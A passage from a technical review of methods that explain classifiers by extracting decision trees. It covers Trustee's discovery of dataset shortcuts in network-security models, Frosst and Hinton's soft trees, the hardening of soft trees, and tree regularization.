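Bastani and colleagues also tested the tree on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about a 31-node tree and five matching questions about a rule list, a chain of if-then rules, each applying only if no earlier rule does. One question asked which patients a program to stop smoking should target to reduce diabetes risk.

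The students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), even though the tree was much larger. One question required them to see that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients who take arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. A separate part of the study, about a controller that balances a pole on a cart, found no significant difference between a tree and a set of unordered rules.

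An explanation can be easy to read but wrong about the model, so Bastani and colleagues checked the answers against the forest's behaviour on generated patients. They could do this for four of the five questions. The answers implied by the tree were right about the forest for all four, and those implied by the rule list were right for three.

The study is therefore evidence that people with technical training can read a 31-node tree correctly. Its tasks did not include finding faults, and none tested whether doctors could use the tree without help.

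### Faults with a known answer

Planting a fault on purpose gives a cleaner test of the method. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a workshop paper on the same algorithm, Bastani, Kim and Bastani trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. They included the time until recurrence as a feature, which gives away the answer. They then extracted a seven-node tree from each of ten forests. The leaked feature appeared in all ten trees and was at the root of six.

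A feature that is missing from a tree can still affect the teacher. In forests that predict students' grades on a 20-point scale, gender appeared in seven of ten extracted trees. Those seven forests' predictions differed between male and female students by 0.31 to 0.70 points on average. In the other three forests, the difference was 0.11 to 0.32 points. Small trees tend to leave out weak effects, so an auditor who finds no split on gender in a tree should still measure gender's effect on the model directly.

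In the same paper, Bastani and colleagues examined ten neural networks trained to identify the origin of wines. Five had F1 scores of at least 0.955, and five scored 0.741 or less. The presence of a test on "chlorides" in the top three layers of the extracted trees almost perfectly distinguished the failing networks from the others. This suggests that reliance on chlorides may have caused the failures, but they did not test whether it did.

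### How Trustee builds a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, designed Trustee for network operators who have to decide whether to trust a classifier. It treats the teacher as a black box and normally uses the teacher's own training data instead of generating new inputs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Label the training data with the teacher's outputs.
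2. Draw a random sample (30% of the data is the suggested starting point), divide it into a training part and a test part, and grow a CART tree on the training part.
3. Find the test examples on which the tree and the teacher disagree, and add them to the data again with the teacher's labels. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 50 times, so that difficult examples become more common.
4. Keep the tree with the highest fidelity and prune it.
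5. Repeat the whole process, for example ten times, and output the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

With these settings, Trustee grows 500 trees and outputs one. Its pruning method keeps the k branches that classify the most inputs, so the user decides how many rules to read by setting k. But removing the smaller branches may hide faults that occur in rare cases.

Jacobs and colleagues tested what the extra steps contribute. Adding the difficult examples again made the largest trees about 20% smaller and raised their fidelity by 2–3%, but it was unnecessary for small trees. When they ran Trustee 50 times on one task without step 5, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few had a mean agreement with the others of only about 80%. Step 5 is meant to avoid showing the user one of these unusual trees.

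Because Trustee only repeats existing examples, Jacobs and colleagues had to create or collect new traffic to test what the trees suggested.

### A VPN detector that used file headers

One model they examined was a published convolutional neural network that detects whether traffic passes through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection through another server. The network takes the first 784 bytes of each session as input, and its reported precision and recall were at least 99.9%. Trustee's tree had seven nodes, including three decision nodes, and it matched the network's output on every test case.

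The three tests use bytes 43, 47 and 49, which contain no information about whether traffic is encrypted or goes through a VPN. Jacobs and colleagues examined the raw files and found that all the non-VPN recordings include an Ethernet header, the part of a packet that holds hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN recordings do not. Bytes from position 40 onwards therefore have different meanings in the two classes. In most VPN samples, byte 49 gives the transport protocol and is either 6 or 17. In non-VPN samples, it is part of the sending computer's hardware address, and for most of those computers it was above 17. Testing whether byte 49 is at most 17 therefore separates nearly all the samples.

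To find out whether the network depended on these bytes, Jacobs and colleagues changed them in the VPN samples to look like non-VPN traffic. If the network worked like the tree, it would now misclassify every VPN sample. They then altered longer ranges of bytes:

| Bytes changed | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

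Changing the three bytes the tree used had no effect, so the network did not need them, even though the tree had perfect fidelity on the test set. Many other bytes also differ between the two kinds of recording, and the network could use those instead. The tree was still useful because it led the researchers to the right part of the input and to the fault in the data.

The network might have failed in the last row only because inputs that start with 128 random bytes look unlike anything in the training data. But it did little better than guessing even though 656 of the 784 bytes were unchanged. Together with the mismatched headers, which anyone can verify in the files, this is strong evidence that the network had not learned to recognise VPN traffic in general.

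The data set has other shortcuts. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) studied it for the related task of identifying which application produced the traffic. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of two port numbers and protocol were unique to it, so a classifier could do well without learning anything from the content of the packets.

### Attacks that changed slightly

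A second case concerns Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back parts of its memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used data set of simulated attacks, and reproduced the excellent published results. The tree Trustee extracted had a fidelity of 0.99 but 899 nodes, far too many to read, so the researchers kept only the three largest branches. The root of the pruned tree separates all Heartbleed samples by the size of the largest packet the server sends back.

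When Jacobs and colleagues removed this feature, another, the total time between the server's packets, separated the attack almost perfectly. In the raw traffic, the simulated attacker never closed the connection between requests, which made this total very large. They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each successful request. The forest, which had scored a perfect F1 on the original test data, detected none of them.

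This experiment shows that the forest was fragile and that the tree differed from it. The new attacks had about the same maximum packet size as the old ones, so the tree's root test would probably still have caught them. As with the VPN detector, a tree that matched its teacher on the available data wrongly predicted the effect of a change to the data.

Tests supported the tree's prediction more strongly for Kitsune, a system of small neural networks that gives traffic an anomaly score. Jacobs and colleagues examined how it detects Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras. After pruning, Trustee's tree had only two tests, both on the number of recent packets, yet it still explained 94% of the variation in Kitsune's scores. This suggested that Kitsune was mostly measuring traffic volume. In the recorded attack, infected devices flooded the network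 with about six times the normal number of packets per second. When the researchers spread out these packets without changing their order, the anomaly scores fell into the range for harmless traffic. The researchers could not fully explain why some harmless packets got high scores after the change.

A third intrusion detector, nPrintML, shows why removing a shortcut may not be enough. Its inputs are 4,480 individual bits from packet headers, and Trustee's tree matched it with a fidelity of 0.999. The tree's top tests used the time-to-live field, a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so this counter is nearly enough to identify the class. Jacobs and colleagues removed the field and retrained the model, then did the same with the next most important features. Even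 with only one optional header field left, the model reached an F1 of 0.990. On traffic from a university campus, however, the original model averaged an F1 of 0.282 and detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. Another detection system supplied the labels for that traffic and may have made errors, but these are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### Later uses and an independent test

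The Heartbleed shortcut also affects more recent models. In *netFound*, Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023) corrected the data set as Jacobs and colleagues had proposed, by splitting the long connection into separate attacks. Three traffic models pretrained on large amounts of data had F1 scores of about 99.99 out of 100 on the original version and about 0 on the corrected one. The researchers' own model, netFound, stayed at 99.98. They had an interest in this result, and several of them had also worked on Trustee, but the other three models' failure confirms that the fault was in the data and not limited to one random forest.

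The January 2025 editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* covers nine published networking models that Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues had examined, mostly with Trustee. They judged none of the models credible and traced every fault to how the training data had been collected, generated, represented or used. Their survey was informal and included only reproducible models with nearly perfect scores, so it does not show how common such faults are across the field.

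*Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods* (Fu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from outside this group, also used Trustee, applying it to a convolutional network that detects attacks on a car's internal network. The thesis combined Trustee with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Both methods identified message timing as the main signal. The network's errors support this, since it performed much worse on attacks that preserve normal timing. Both methods also suggested that the network recognised one type of attack partly by the interface on which the messages arrived. The link between that interface and the attack is probably a peculiarity of the data set. An experiment that changed the interface would give stronger evidence that the network relies on it than agreement between two explanations does.

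Trustee did less well in *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with other methods on an autoencoder, a neural network that flags traffic it cannot reconstruct well. On three data sets, Trustee's trees agreed with the autoencoder on only 47% to 60% of test inputs. Jacobs and colleagues had reported a fidelity of 0.99 for Kitsune, which also consists of autoencoders, but that figure is not directly comparable because it measures how well the tree predicts a numerical score. Another difference is that Jacobs and colleagues extracted their tree from an equal mix of harmless and anomalous packets, whereas Fu, Wei and colleagues gave the extraction methods only harmless traffic and then tested them on attacks as well.

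That restriction probably explains only part of Trustee's poor result, because another method, which extracts interval-based rules, reached 93% to 95% under the same conditions. Fu, Wei and colleagues think a single tree was too coarse for the autoencoder's boundary. They were promoting their own detector, which needs no separate explanation, but the comparison is still a useful warning that the high fidelity in the original Trustee cases does not carry over to every model and data set.

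*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) searches for shortcuts in the traffic data without using a trained model, arguing that the results of a model-based search depend on the model and the interpretability tool. A search of the data could have found the mismatched VPN headers before anyone trained a network on them. However, it cannot determine which of the available shortcuts a particular network uses, and even a tree with perfect fidelity did not determine this for the VPN detector.

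## Soft decision trees trained on a network's outputs

TREPAN, Trustee and the method of Bastani and colleagues all grow hard trees one split at a time, and when they copy a classifier they use only its predicted class for each input. In 2017, Frosst and Hinton instead trained all the nodes of a soft tree together, using the network's soft targets. They meant the tree to replace the network, so they judged it by its accuracy.

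Training on the network's outputs made the tree more accurate on all three reported data sets. But each test in the tree is a weighted sum of all the input features, and later attempts to simplify such tests have often lost most of what the tree had learned.

### Gates, leaves and the most probable path

Frosst and Hinton call the weights w_i at node i a filter. They also add a factor β to the usual soft split, so that an input x takes the right branch with probability

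p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i·x + b_i)),

and the left branch otherwise. The factor β is an inverse temperature, which controls how sharply the node decides. If w_i·x + b_i is 0.5, the probability of going right is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 10.

Each leaf's distribution Q is a softmax over one learned number per class. Frosst and Hinton call their model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots" because, after training, each leaf outputs the same distribution for every input.

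Suppose a tree of depth 2 classifies handwritten digits as 3 or 8. For one image, the root gives the left branch a probability of 0.8. The left node then splits 0.6 to 0.4 between its leaves, and the right node splits evenly.

| Leaf | Path probability | Leaf's probability for "3" | Leaf's probability for "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
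| C | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The most probable leaf, A, predicts "3", but averaging over all leaves gives "3" a probability of only 0.288 + 0.032 + 0.020 + 0.050 = 0.39, so the averaged prediction is "8".

Two tests explain why the image reached leaf A, but the averaged answer depends on all three tests and all four leaves, so no single path explains it. In a tree of depth 8, a single path has eight tests, while the average depends on all 255. The computation needed for the average also doubles with each level. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) describes a chip that predicts low blood sugar and avoids computing the full average by sampling paths at random and averaging only the leaves they reach.

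Answering from the most probable leaf makes the explanation short but incomplete. In the example, leaf A has less than half of the total path probability. The path to the most probable leaf can even take the less likely branch at some node. If the root assigns 0.55 to the left branch and 0.45 to the right, and the left node splits evenly, each leaf on the left gets 0.275. If the right node assigns 90% to one of its leaves, that leaf gets 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and is the most probable. The tests on its path do not show why it was chosen, because that also depends on how the left node splits.

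### The loss and the balance penalty

The target T for each training image combines the true label with the network's probabilities. Frosst and Hinton describe the loss as the cross-entropy between each leaf's distribution and the target, weighted by the leaf's path probability:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ,

where P_ℓ(x) is the path probability of leaf ℓ. The formula printed in their paper is different, because it takes a further logarithm of the weighted sum. That sum is negative, since the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The version above follows their description in words.

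If the target for the example image is 0.7 for "3" and 0.3 for "8", the cross-entropies of the four leaves are 0.63, 1.64, 1.19 and 0.69. Multiplying each by its path probability and adding the results gives a loss of 1.02, about half of which comes from leaf B. Gradient descent reduces the loss by making the image less likely to reach B and by moving B's distribution towards the target. The loss trains each leaf to match the target on its own, which suits a tree that predicts from a single leaf.

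Left to itself, this training often gets stuck. The gradient at a node is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an undecided node but only about 0.001 for a node that sends an input right with probability 0.999. If a node sends nearly everything one way early in training, it hardly changes afterwards, and the subtree on the other side learns almost nothing. Frosst and Hinton therefore measure the average share of inputs that each node sends right,

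α_i = Σ_x P_i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P_i(x),

where P_i(x) is the probability that x reaches node i. They then add a penalty for uneven use:

C = −λ Σ_i [0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i)].

A node that divides its inputs evenly adds 0.69λ to the loss, and one that sends 99% of them the same way adds 2.31λ.

Dividing the images evenly is a sensible aim near the root but less so near the leaves, where a node may only have to separate two digits, one of which is much more common among the images that reach it. Frosst and Hinton therefore make the penalty's strength proportional to 2^(−d), where d is the node's depth, so it halves at each level. Few images in each training batch reach the lower nodes, which makes α_i a noisy estimate there, so Frosst and Hinton average it over a longer period the deeper the node is. They report that these two changes together gave much better test accuracy but don't say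 how much better.

### Results with and without a teacher

Besides MNIST, Frosst and Hinton used two classification tasks. Letter involves identifying printed capital letters from numerical measurements of them, and Connect4 involves predicting the outcome of a game of Connect Four from a board position.

| Data set | Tree depth | Tree trained on true labels | Tree trained with the network's help | Network | Share of gap closed |
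|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble) | 17% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported | unknown |

*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) reports a network that reached 86.62% accuracy on Connect4. If Frosst and Hinton's network was about as accurate, training their tree on its outputs closed roughly a quarter of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network.

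The baseline matters a lot here, because researchers have since found better ways to train oblique trees without a teacher. Karthikeyan, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared several of them in *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent*, including tree alternating optimization (TAO), which improves the nodes at one depth while holding the rest of the tree fixed. TAO's hard trees reached 95.05% on MNIST, 87.41% on Letter and 81.21% on Connect4. The distilled soft tree is still ahead on MNIST but 6.4 points behind on Letter. The experiments may have used different test sets, so the 0.6-point difference on Connect4 means little. On Letter, though, a better training method seems to have improved accuracy more than a teacher did.

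Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, but it can be bounded from their accuracy figures. The MNIST tree must have agreed with its network on between 95.97% and 97.55% of test images. On Letter, the tree is wrong on 19.0% of inputs and the ensemble on 4.1%, so fidelity lies between 76.9% and 85.1%. The Letter tree would therefore be a poor explanation of the ensemble, even if it were useful as a replacement.

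### Whether eight filters are an explanation

In the depth-8 MNIST tree, the explanation for one image consists of the eight filters on its path and the direction taken at each. Those eight filters are 3% of the tree's 255, but they still contain 6,272 weights.

Frosst and Hinton display each filter as an image to make it easier to understand. In a smaller tree, of depth 4, one of the lowest nodes only has to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter detects ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect4 tree, the root's filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, which they take to be two distinct kinds of game.

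These examples are persuasive, but they come from the bottom of the tree, where a filter has only a few classes to separate. A filter near the root of the MNIST tree has to separate several digits from several others with a single weighted sum. Even when the picture of a filter is clear, a reader cannot be sure from it which branch a given image will take, because many faint weights can outweigh a few strong ones. Pictures also require inputs with a spatial layout, and Frosst and Hinton say they concentrated on such data for this reason. They did not test whether people could follow the tree's decisions.

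### Ordinary trees that learn logits

Liu and colleagues used the network's soft outputs to train an ordinary CART tree, which tests one feature at each split. The tree uses regression to predict all of the network's logits at once. Each split reduces the squared error of these predictions, each leaf stores the average logits of its training examples, and a softmax then gives the class.

The method uses logits instead of probabilities so that differences between very unlikely classes do not vanish. This also gives more weight to examples the network classifies confidently. Suppose three images reach a leaf, with logits for "3" and "8" of (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2). The average is (2, 1.33), so the leaf predicts "3", although the network classifies two of the three images as "8". Averaging the probabilities would give "8".

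Their MNIST network scored 99.25% and their Connect4 network scored 86.62%. The third column below gives the score of the better of two ordinary trees, one grown with Gini impurity and the other with entropy.

| Data set | Maximum depth | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained on logits | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 68.49% | 71.19% | 9% |
| MNIST | 8 | 80.07% | 81.25% | 6% |
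| MNIST | 10 | 84.50% | 86.55% | 14% |
| Connect4 | 6 | 68.35% | 69.43% | 6% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 67.50% | 70.70% | 17% |
| Connect4 | 10 | 70.44% | 73.42% | 18% |

Liu and colleagues report an improvement of about 1% to 5%. The upper end comes from comparisons with the weaker of the two ordinary trees. The gain over the better one is 0.8 to 3.2 points at depths 6 to 10. Without a depth limit, it falls to 0.9 points on MNIST and 1.5 on Connect4. Liu and colleagues explain that the trees trained on labels grow much deeper without the limit, which makes up for part of the difference but makes them harder to read.

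At depth 8 on MNIST, the logit tree is 15.5 points less accurate than the soft tree, although their teachers were almost equally good. Most of this gap probably comes from testing one pixel at a time, since TAO's oblique trees reached 95% with hard splits and no teacher. Single-pixel tests are also not very informative to a reader, even though they are simple.

Liu and colleagues used the network's logits on its own training examples. A network tends to be overconfident on these examples, which leaves less information in its outputs. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) instead obtains soft labels by cross-validation, where a teacher labels only examples left out of its own training. The tree learns from the average of five such labels for each example.

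### What a soft tree loses when it is hardened

One can train a soft tree and harden it afterwards, instead of growing a hard tree from the start. Sending each input down a single path often reduces accuracy very little if the tree keeps its oblique tests, which use weighted sums of features. Replacing each weighted sum with a test on one feature can make the tree much less accurate.

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) measured how much accuracy is lost by using a single path in a tree that identifies 200 species of birds. The tree tests how closely parts of a photograph, as represented by a neural network, match learned examples. Averaging over the leaves gave an accuracy of 82.20%. Using only the most probable leaf gave 82.19% and agreed with the averaged prediction on 99.9% of images. Following the likelier branch at each node gave 82.07% and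 agreed on 98.7%. After training, most leaves either held almost all their probability on one species or were nearly uniform, and the researchers pruned the uniform ones, which helps explain the small differences. The loss can be larger. *NBDT* (2020), which also places a tree on top of a network's features, found path probabilities more accurate than single-path decisions.

The usual way to get single-feature tests comes from *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019). At each node, the method keeps the feature with the largest weight, drops the others and rescales the threshold. Each leaf then outputs only its most probable action.

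Hardening can reverse a decision in cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a simple rule that works: push right if 3θ + θ′ is positive, where θ is the pole's angle and θ′ is how fast the angle is changing. Hardening keeps only θ, which has the larger weight. If the pole leans slightly right (θ = 0.1) but is swinging back quickly (θ′ = −0.5), the sum is −0.2, so the original rule pushes the cart left, but the hardened rule pushes it right. The feature with the largest weight may not even be the most important. If θ′ varies over a much wider range than θ, it has more influence on the sum despite its smaller weight.

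Ding and colleagues trained soft trees to imitate hand-written controllers and then hardened them in this way. Silva and colleagues hardened soft trees that had learned from rewards without a teacher. Both groups also used the lunar lander task, in which a controller has to land a spacecraft.

| Experiment | Agreement with teacher, before and after | Average reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
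| Ding and colleagues, cart-pole, depth 3 | 94.5% → 50.0% | 500 → 42.5 |
| Ding and colleagues, lunar lander, depth 5 | 87.6% → 51.6% | 191.3 → −93.7 |
| Silva and colleagues, cart-pole | no teacher | 500 → 499.5 |
| Silva and colleagues, lunar lander | no teacher | 97.9 → −88 |

Cart-pole has only two actions, so 50% agreement is about chance level. Yet Silva and colleagues lost almost nothing by hardening their trees on the same task. They reported their best-performing trees, whereas Ding and colleagues averaged over five runs, which may explain part of the difference. A soft tree's accuracy is a poor guide to the hardened tree's accuracy, so anyone who publishes the hardened tree as an explanation needs to test it separately.

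Hardening a soft tree makes it easier to read. Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to work out what a cart-pole controller would do in five situations. The participants were significantly faster with a hardened tree than with a small network whose weights had been simplified for the test, and they rated the tree as easier to interpret and use.

Ding and colleagues tried to reduce the loss from hardening by joining two small trees. The first computes a few weighted sums of the inputs, and the second bases its tests on those sums. On cart-pole, hardening both trees lowered agreement from 95.4% to 83.8% but hardly affected the reward. On lunar lander, hardening a larger version still lowered agreement from 90.4% to 46.8%. The finished model also still contains some weighted sums.

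Making the splits gradually sharper during training does not reliably solve the problem either. Karthikeyan and colleagues tried this on eight regression tasks, and the resulting trees had larger errors than ordinary CART trees on all eight. They also tested a soft tree with a setting that controls how many leaves each input reaches. On the Letter dataset, its accuracy was 95.21% at the softest setting they report and 60.35% when nearly every input reached only one or two leaves. The 95.21% almost equals the accuracy of Frosst and Hinton's ensemble, though the tree was trained without a teacher. Much of a soft tree's accuracy can therefore come from blending many leaves, which a short explanation leaves out.

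Karthikeyan and colleagues' own method makes predictions with hard splits throughout training but treats the splits as smooth when it calculates the gradient, a technique called the straight-through estimator. The resulting oblique trees reached 86.13% on Letter. Marton uses the same technique for trees that test one feature at each split. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) uses it to train control policies directly, so people read the same tree that was trained and nothing is lost in a conversion step.

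### Unstable trees and a heat-pump controller

Two soft trees can behave alike but give different explanations. Ding and colleagues compared the filters of lunar-lander trees trained on the same data and found an average distance of 0.50 between two trained trees, compared with 0.92 between a trained tree and a random one. The distance to the hand-written controller that the trees had imitated was 0.84, nearly as large as for a random tree, although trees of this size chose the controller's action about 85% of the time. A tree's tests are therefore weak evidence of how its teacher reaches a decision.

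Part of the instability comes from training all the nodes at once. A small change near the root redirects inputs and can upset everything the lower nodes have learned. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, address this by growing the soft tree one node at a time:

1. Train the root on all the examples and then fix it.
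2. Divide the examples between the two branches.
3. Find the leaf whose distribution differs most from the teacher's.
4. Train a new node there, using only the examples that reach it, and repeat from step 2 until the tree has the chosen number of nodes.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues trained asymmetric trees, which can be deep where the teacher's behaviour is complicated and shallow elsewhere. Their teacher was a network that sets a heat pump to one of five power levels, based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. It had learned to balance comfort against electricity costs. They trained trees with 3, 7, 15 or 31 decision nodes on two months of data and tested them on another 14 days. With enough nodes, the asymmetric trees came closer to the teacher's average daily reward than full trees of the same size. They show these rewards only as box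 plots, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

This approach loses some of the advantages of a soft tree. As in CART, early splits are final and the lower nodes learn from fewer examples. Van Puyvelde and colleagues also reduce each node to its most heavily weighted feature after training, a step that failed badly for Ding and colleagues. This step may do less damage with only four inputs, but they do not report results from before the conversion.

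### Soft trees that explain one prediction at a time

A tree that is too small to approximate a whole network may still approximate it well near a single input. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a widely used method based on this idea. It generates many slightly altered versions of an input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original.

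Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a soft tree instead. They first fit an ordinary tree to the altered copies and rewrite it as a small network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. They then replace the hard thresholds with smooth functions and adjust the weights by gradient descent. In an example with two classes of wine, softening the splits without this retraining left badly distorted boundaries. Converting between hard and soft trees without retraining can evidently do harm in either direction.

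The experiments explained a network with four hidden layers on eight data sets. Fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the local model reproduces, and a perfect score is 1. Stability is how similar the explanations for one input are when LIME is rerun with new random copies of that input.

| Data set | Fidelity, linear model | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, soft tree | Stability, ordinary tree | Stability, soft tree |
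|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

The soft tree had higher fidelity than the ordinary tree on all eight data sets and beat the linear model on all but Ames Housing, where the network's behaviour near each input seems close to linear. On Digits, even the soft tree left more than 40% of the variation unexplained.

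Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that users can still read such a tree by following one path from root to leaf. But its splits are quite soft, so several leaves contribute to the output and one path accounts for only part of it. With the setting they used, an input 0.5 above a threshold initially gets a value of 0.46 from that test, where a hard split would give 1. They also suggest that less stable explanations could be an advantage, since repeated runs may produce a more faithful one. That could help a researcher who compares many runs, but a loan applicant who receives a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the more faithful ones.

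## Training a network so that a small tree can copy it

The methods described so far leave the teacher network unchanged. If its decisions are too complicated for a small tree, the tree has to be either large or unfaithful. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) changed the network instead. Their method, tree regularization, adds to the training loss a penalty that grows with the length of the paths in the tree that copies the network. A deep network can often reach similar accuracy with many different sets of weights, so they hoped training could find a set that a small tree can copy.

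### The average path length

The network is trained to minimise

Σ_n loss(y_n, ŷ_n) + λ Ω(W),

where y_n is the true label, ŷ_n is the network's prediction, W holds the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find Ω(W), one fits a CART tree to the network's current predictions, prunes it, and counts the tests that each training input passes on its way to a leaf. Ω(W) is the average of these counts.

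Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, print a tree with seven tests that copies a network for predicting which intensive-care patients need a ventilator. The first test, on a score for consciousness, settles two thirds of the hourly patient records:

| Tests passed | Records |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67,874 |
| 3 | 25,959 |
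| 4 | 2,969 |
| 5 | 1,535 |
| 6 | 2,515 |

The counts add up to 180,392 tests for 100,852 records, an average path length of 1.79.

Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the number of nodes because a person follows only one path at a time, and a good tree may need a few long branches for unusual cases. When they penalised the number of nodes instead, the network tended to jump straight from a complicated, accurate solution to a simple, inaccurate one as the penalty increased. However, an average reveals little about unusual cases, such as the 2,515 records above that need six tests.

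### A second network that estimates the penalty

Gradient descent adjusts each weight using the slope of the penalty, which is the rate at which the penalty changes as that weight changes slightly. Such a change usually flips none of the network's yes-or-no predictions, so CART grows the same tree and the path length stays the same. Occasionally a prediction flips and the length jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so gradient descent can't use it to determine which way to adjust the weights.

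Wu and colleagues get around this with a second, much smaller network, the estimator. Its input is the full list of the main network's weights, and its output is an estimate of the average path length, which does change smoothly with the weights. It learns by minimising

Σ_j (Ω(W_j) − Ω̂(W_j))² + ε‖ξ‖²,

where the W_j are sets of weights with known path lengths, Ω̂ is the estimate, and the last term keeps the estimator's own weights ξ small.

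Each training step of the main network supplies only one new example for the estimator, so Wu and colleagues add examples from randomly generated weights and from separate runs without the penalty. They also discard old examples, which no longer resemble the current network, and retrain the estimator regularly (every 25 passes through the data in the real tasks). In a speech task, a pass that included retraining took 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,116 seconds for a pass with an ordinary L2 penalty (on the sum of the squared weights). The extra time is small when averaged over 25 passes.

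The estimator's task is very hard because it typically learned from about 100 examples at a time, while one of the networks had 41,400 weights. The 2017 paper reports stable results on synthetic data, where seven of ten runs with a strong penalty produced trees with the same structure. But Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the estimator was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions. Generating extra examples by mixing recent sets of weights cut the estimator's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. In another comparison, fixing the random choices that their software makes when growing a tree cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024.

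### Results at matched path length

The first test used a toy dataset of 500 points in a square, labeled by whether they lay above a parabola, with some labels near the curve flipped. L2 penalties gave rounded boundaries, and L1 penalties (on the sum of the weights' absolute values) gave sharper ones, but neither produced a network that was both accurate and easy for a short tree to copy. Tree regularization produced boundaries made of horizontal and vertical steps, and its networks had higher AUC than the L1 and L2 networks when the average path length was below 5. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

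Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, partly explains why L2 fails. For networks with one hidden layer, a measure closely tied to the L2 penalty becomes infinite when the network reproduces a tree's sudden jumps from 0 to 1. The measure can stay finite when a smooth score with a fixed cutoff reproduces a box-shaped region exactly. An L2 penalty therefore allows tree-like decisions but does not specifically encourage them.

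The main experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary. The medical tasks used records from 11,786 patients with sepsis and 53,236 with HIV. The speech task was to recognise "stop" sounds such as "b" and "g" in TIMIT, a collection of recordings from 630 speakers.

| Task | Average path length | AUC gain over L1 and L2 | Fidelity of the tree |
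|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, five outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 | 81–93% |
| HIV, low count of CD4 immune cells | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 84% |
| HIV, not taking medication as prescribed | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 | 90% |
| TIMIT | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 | 85% |

Wu and colleagues also report that directly trained trees could not match these networks at short path lengths. But this compares a tree's AUC with a network's, and someone who works through the copied tree by hand gets the tree's answer, which differs from the network's in 7% to 19% of cases. For one sepsis task, the 2021 paper makes the fairer comparison, between copied trees and CART trees of similar path length. The copied trees performed better in the middle of the range, so some of the benefit carries over to the copied tree, at least on that task.

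A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because most of its tests concern breathing. The tree for death in hospital puzzled him because it gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to others with it. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue about variables missing from the data. A simpler possibility is that the printed labels are reversed. In the 2021 version, the tree predicts survival for all patients over 64 with raised blood urea, a sign of kidney trouble, and the labels on a companion tree imply that the network predicted death within 90 days for 94% of records. If the labels are reversed, reading the tree exposed an error in the figure rather than in the network.

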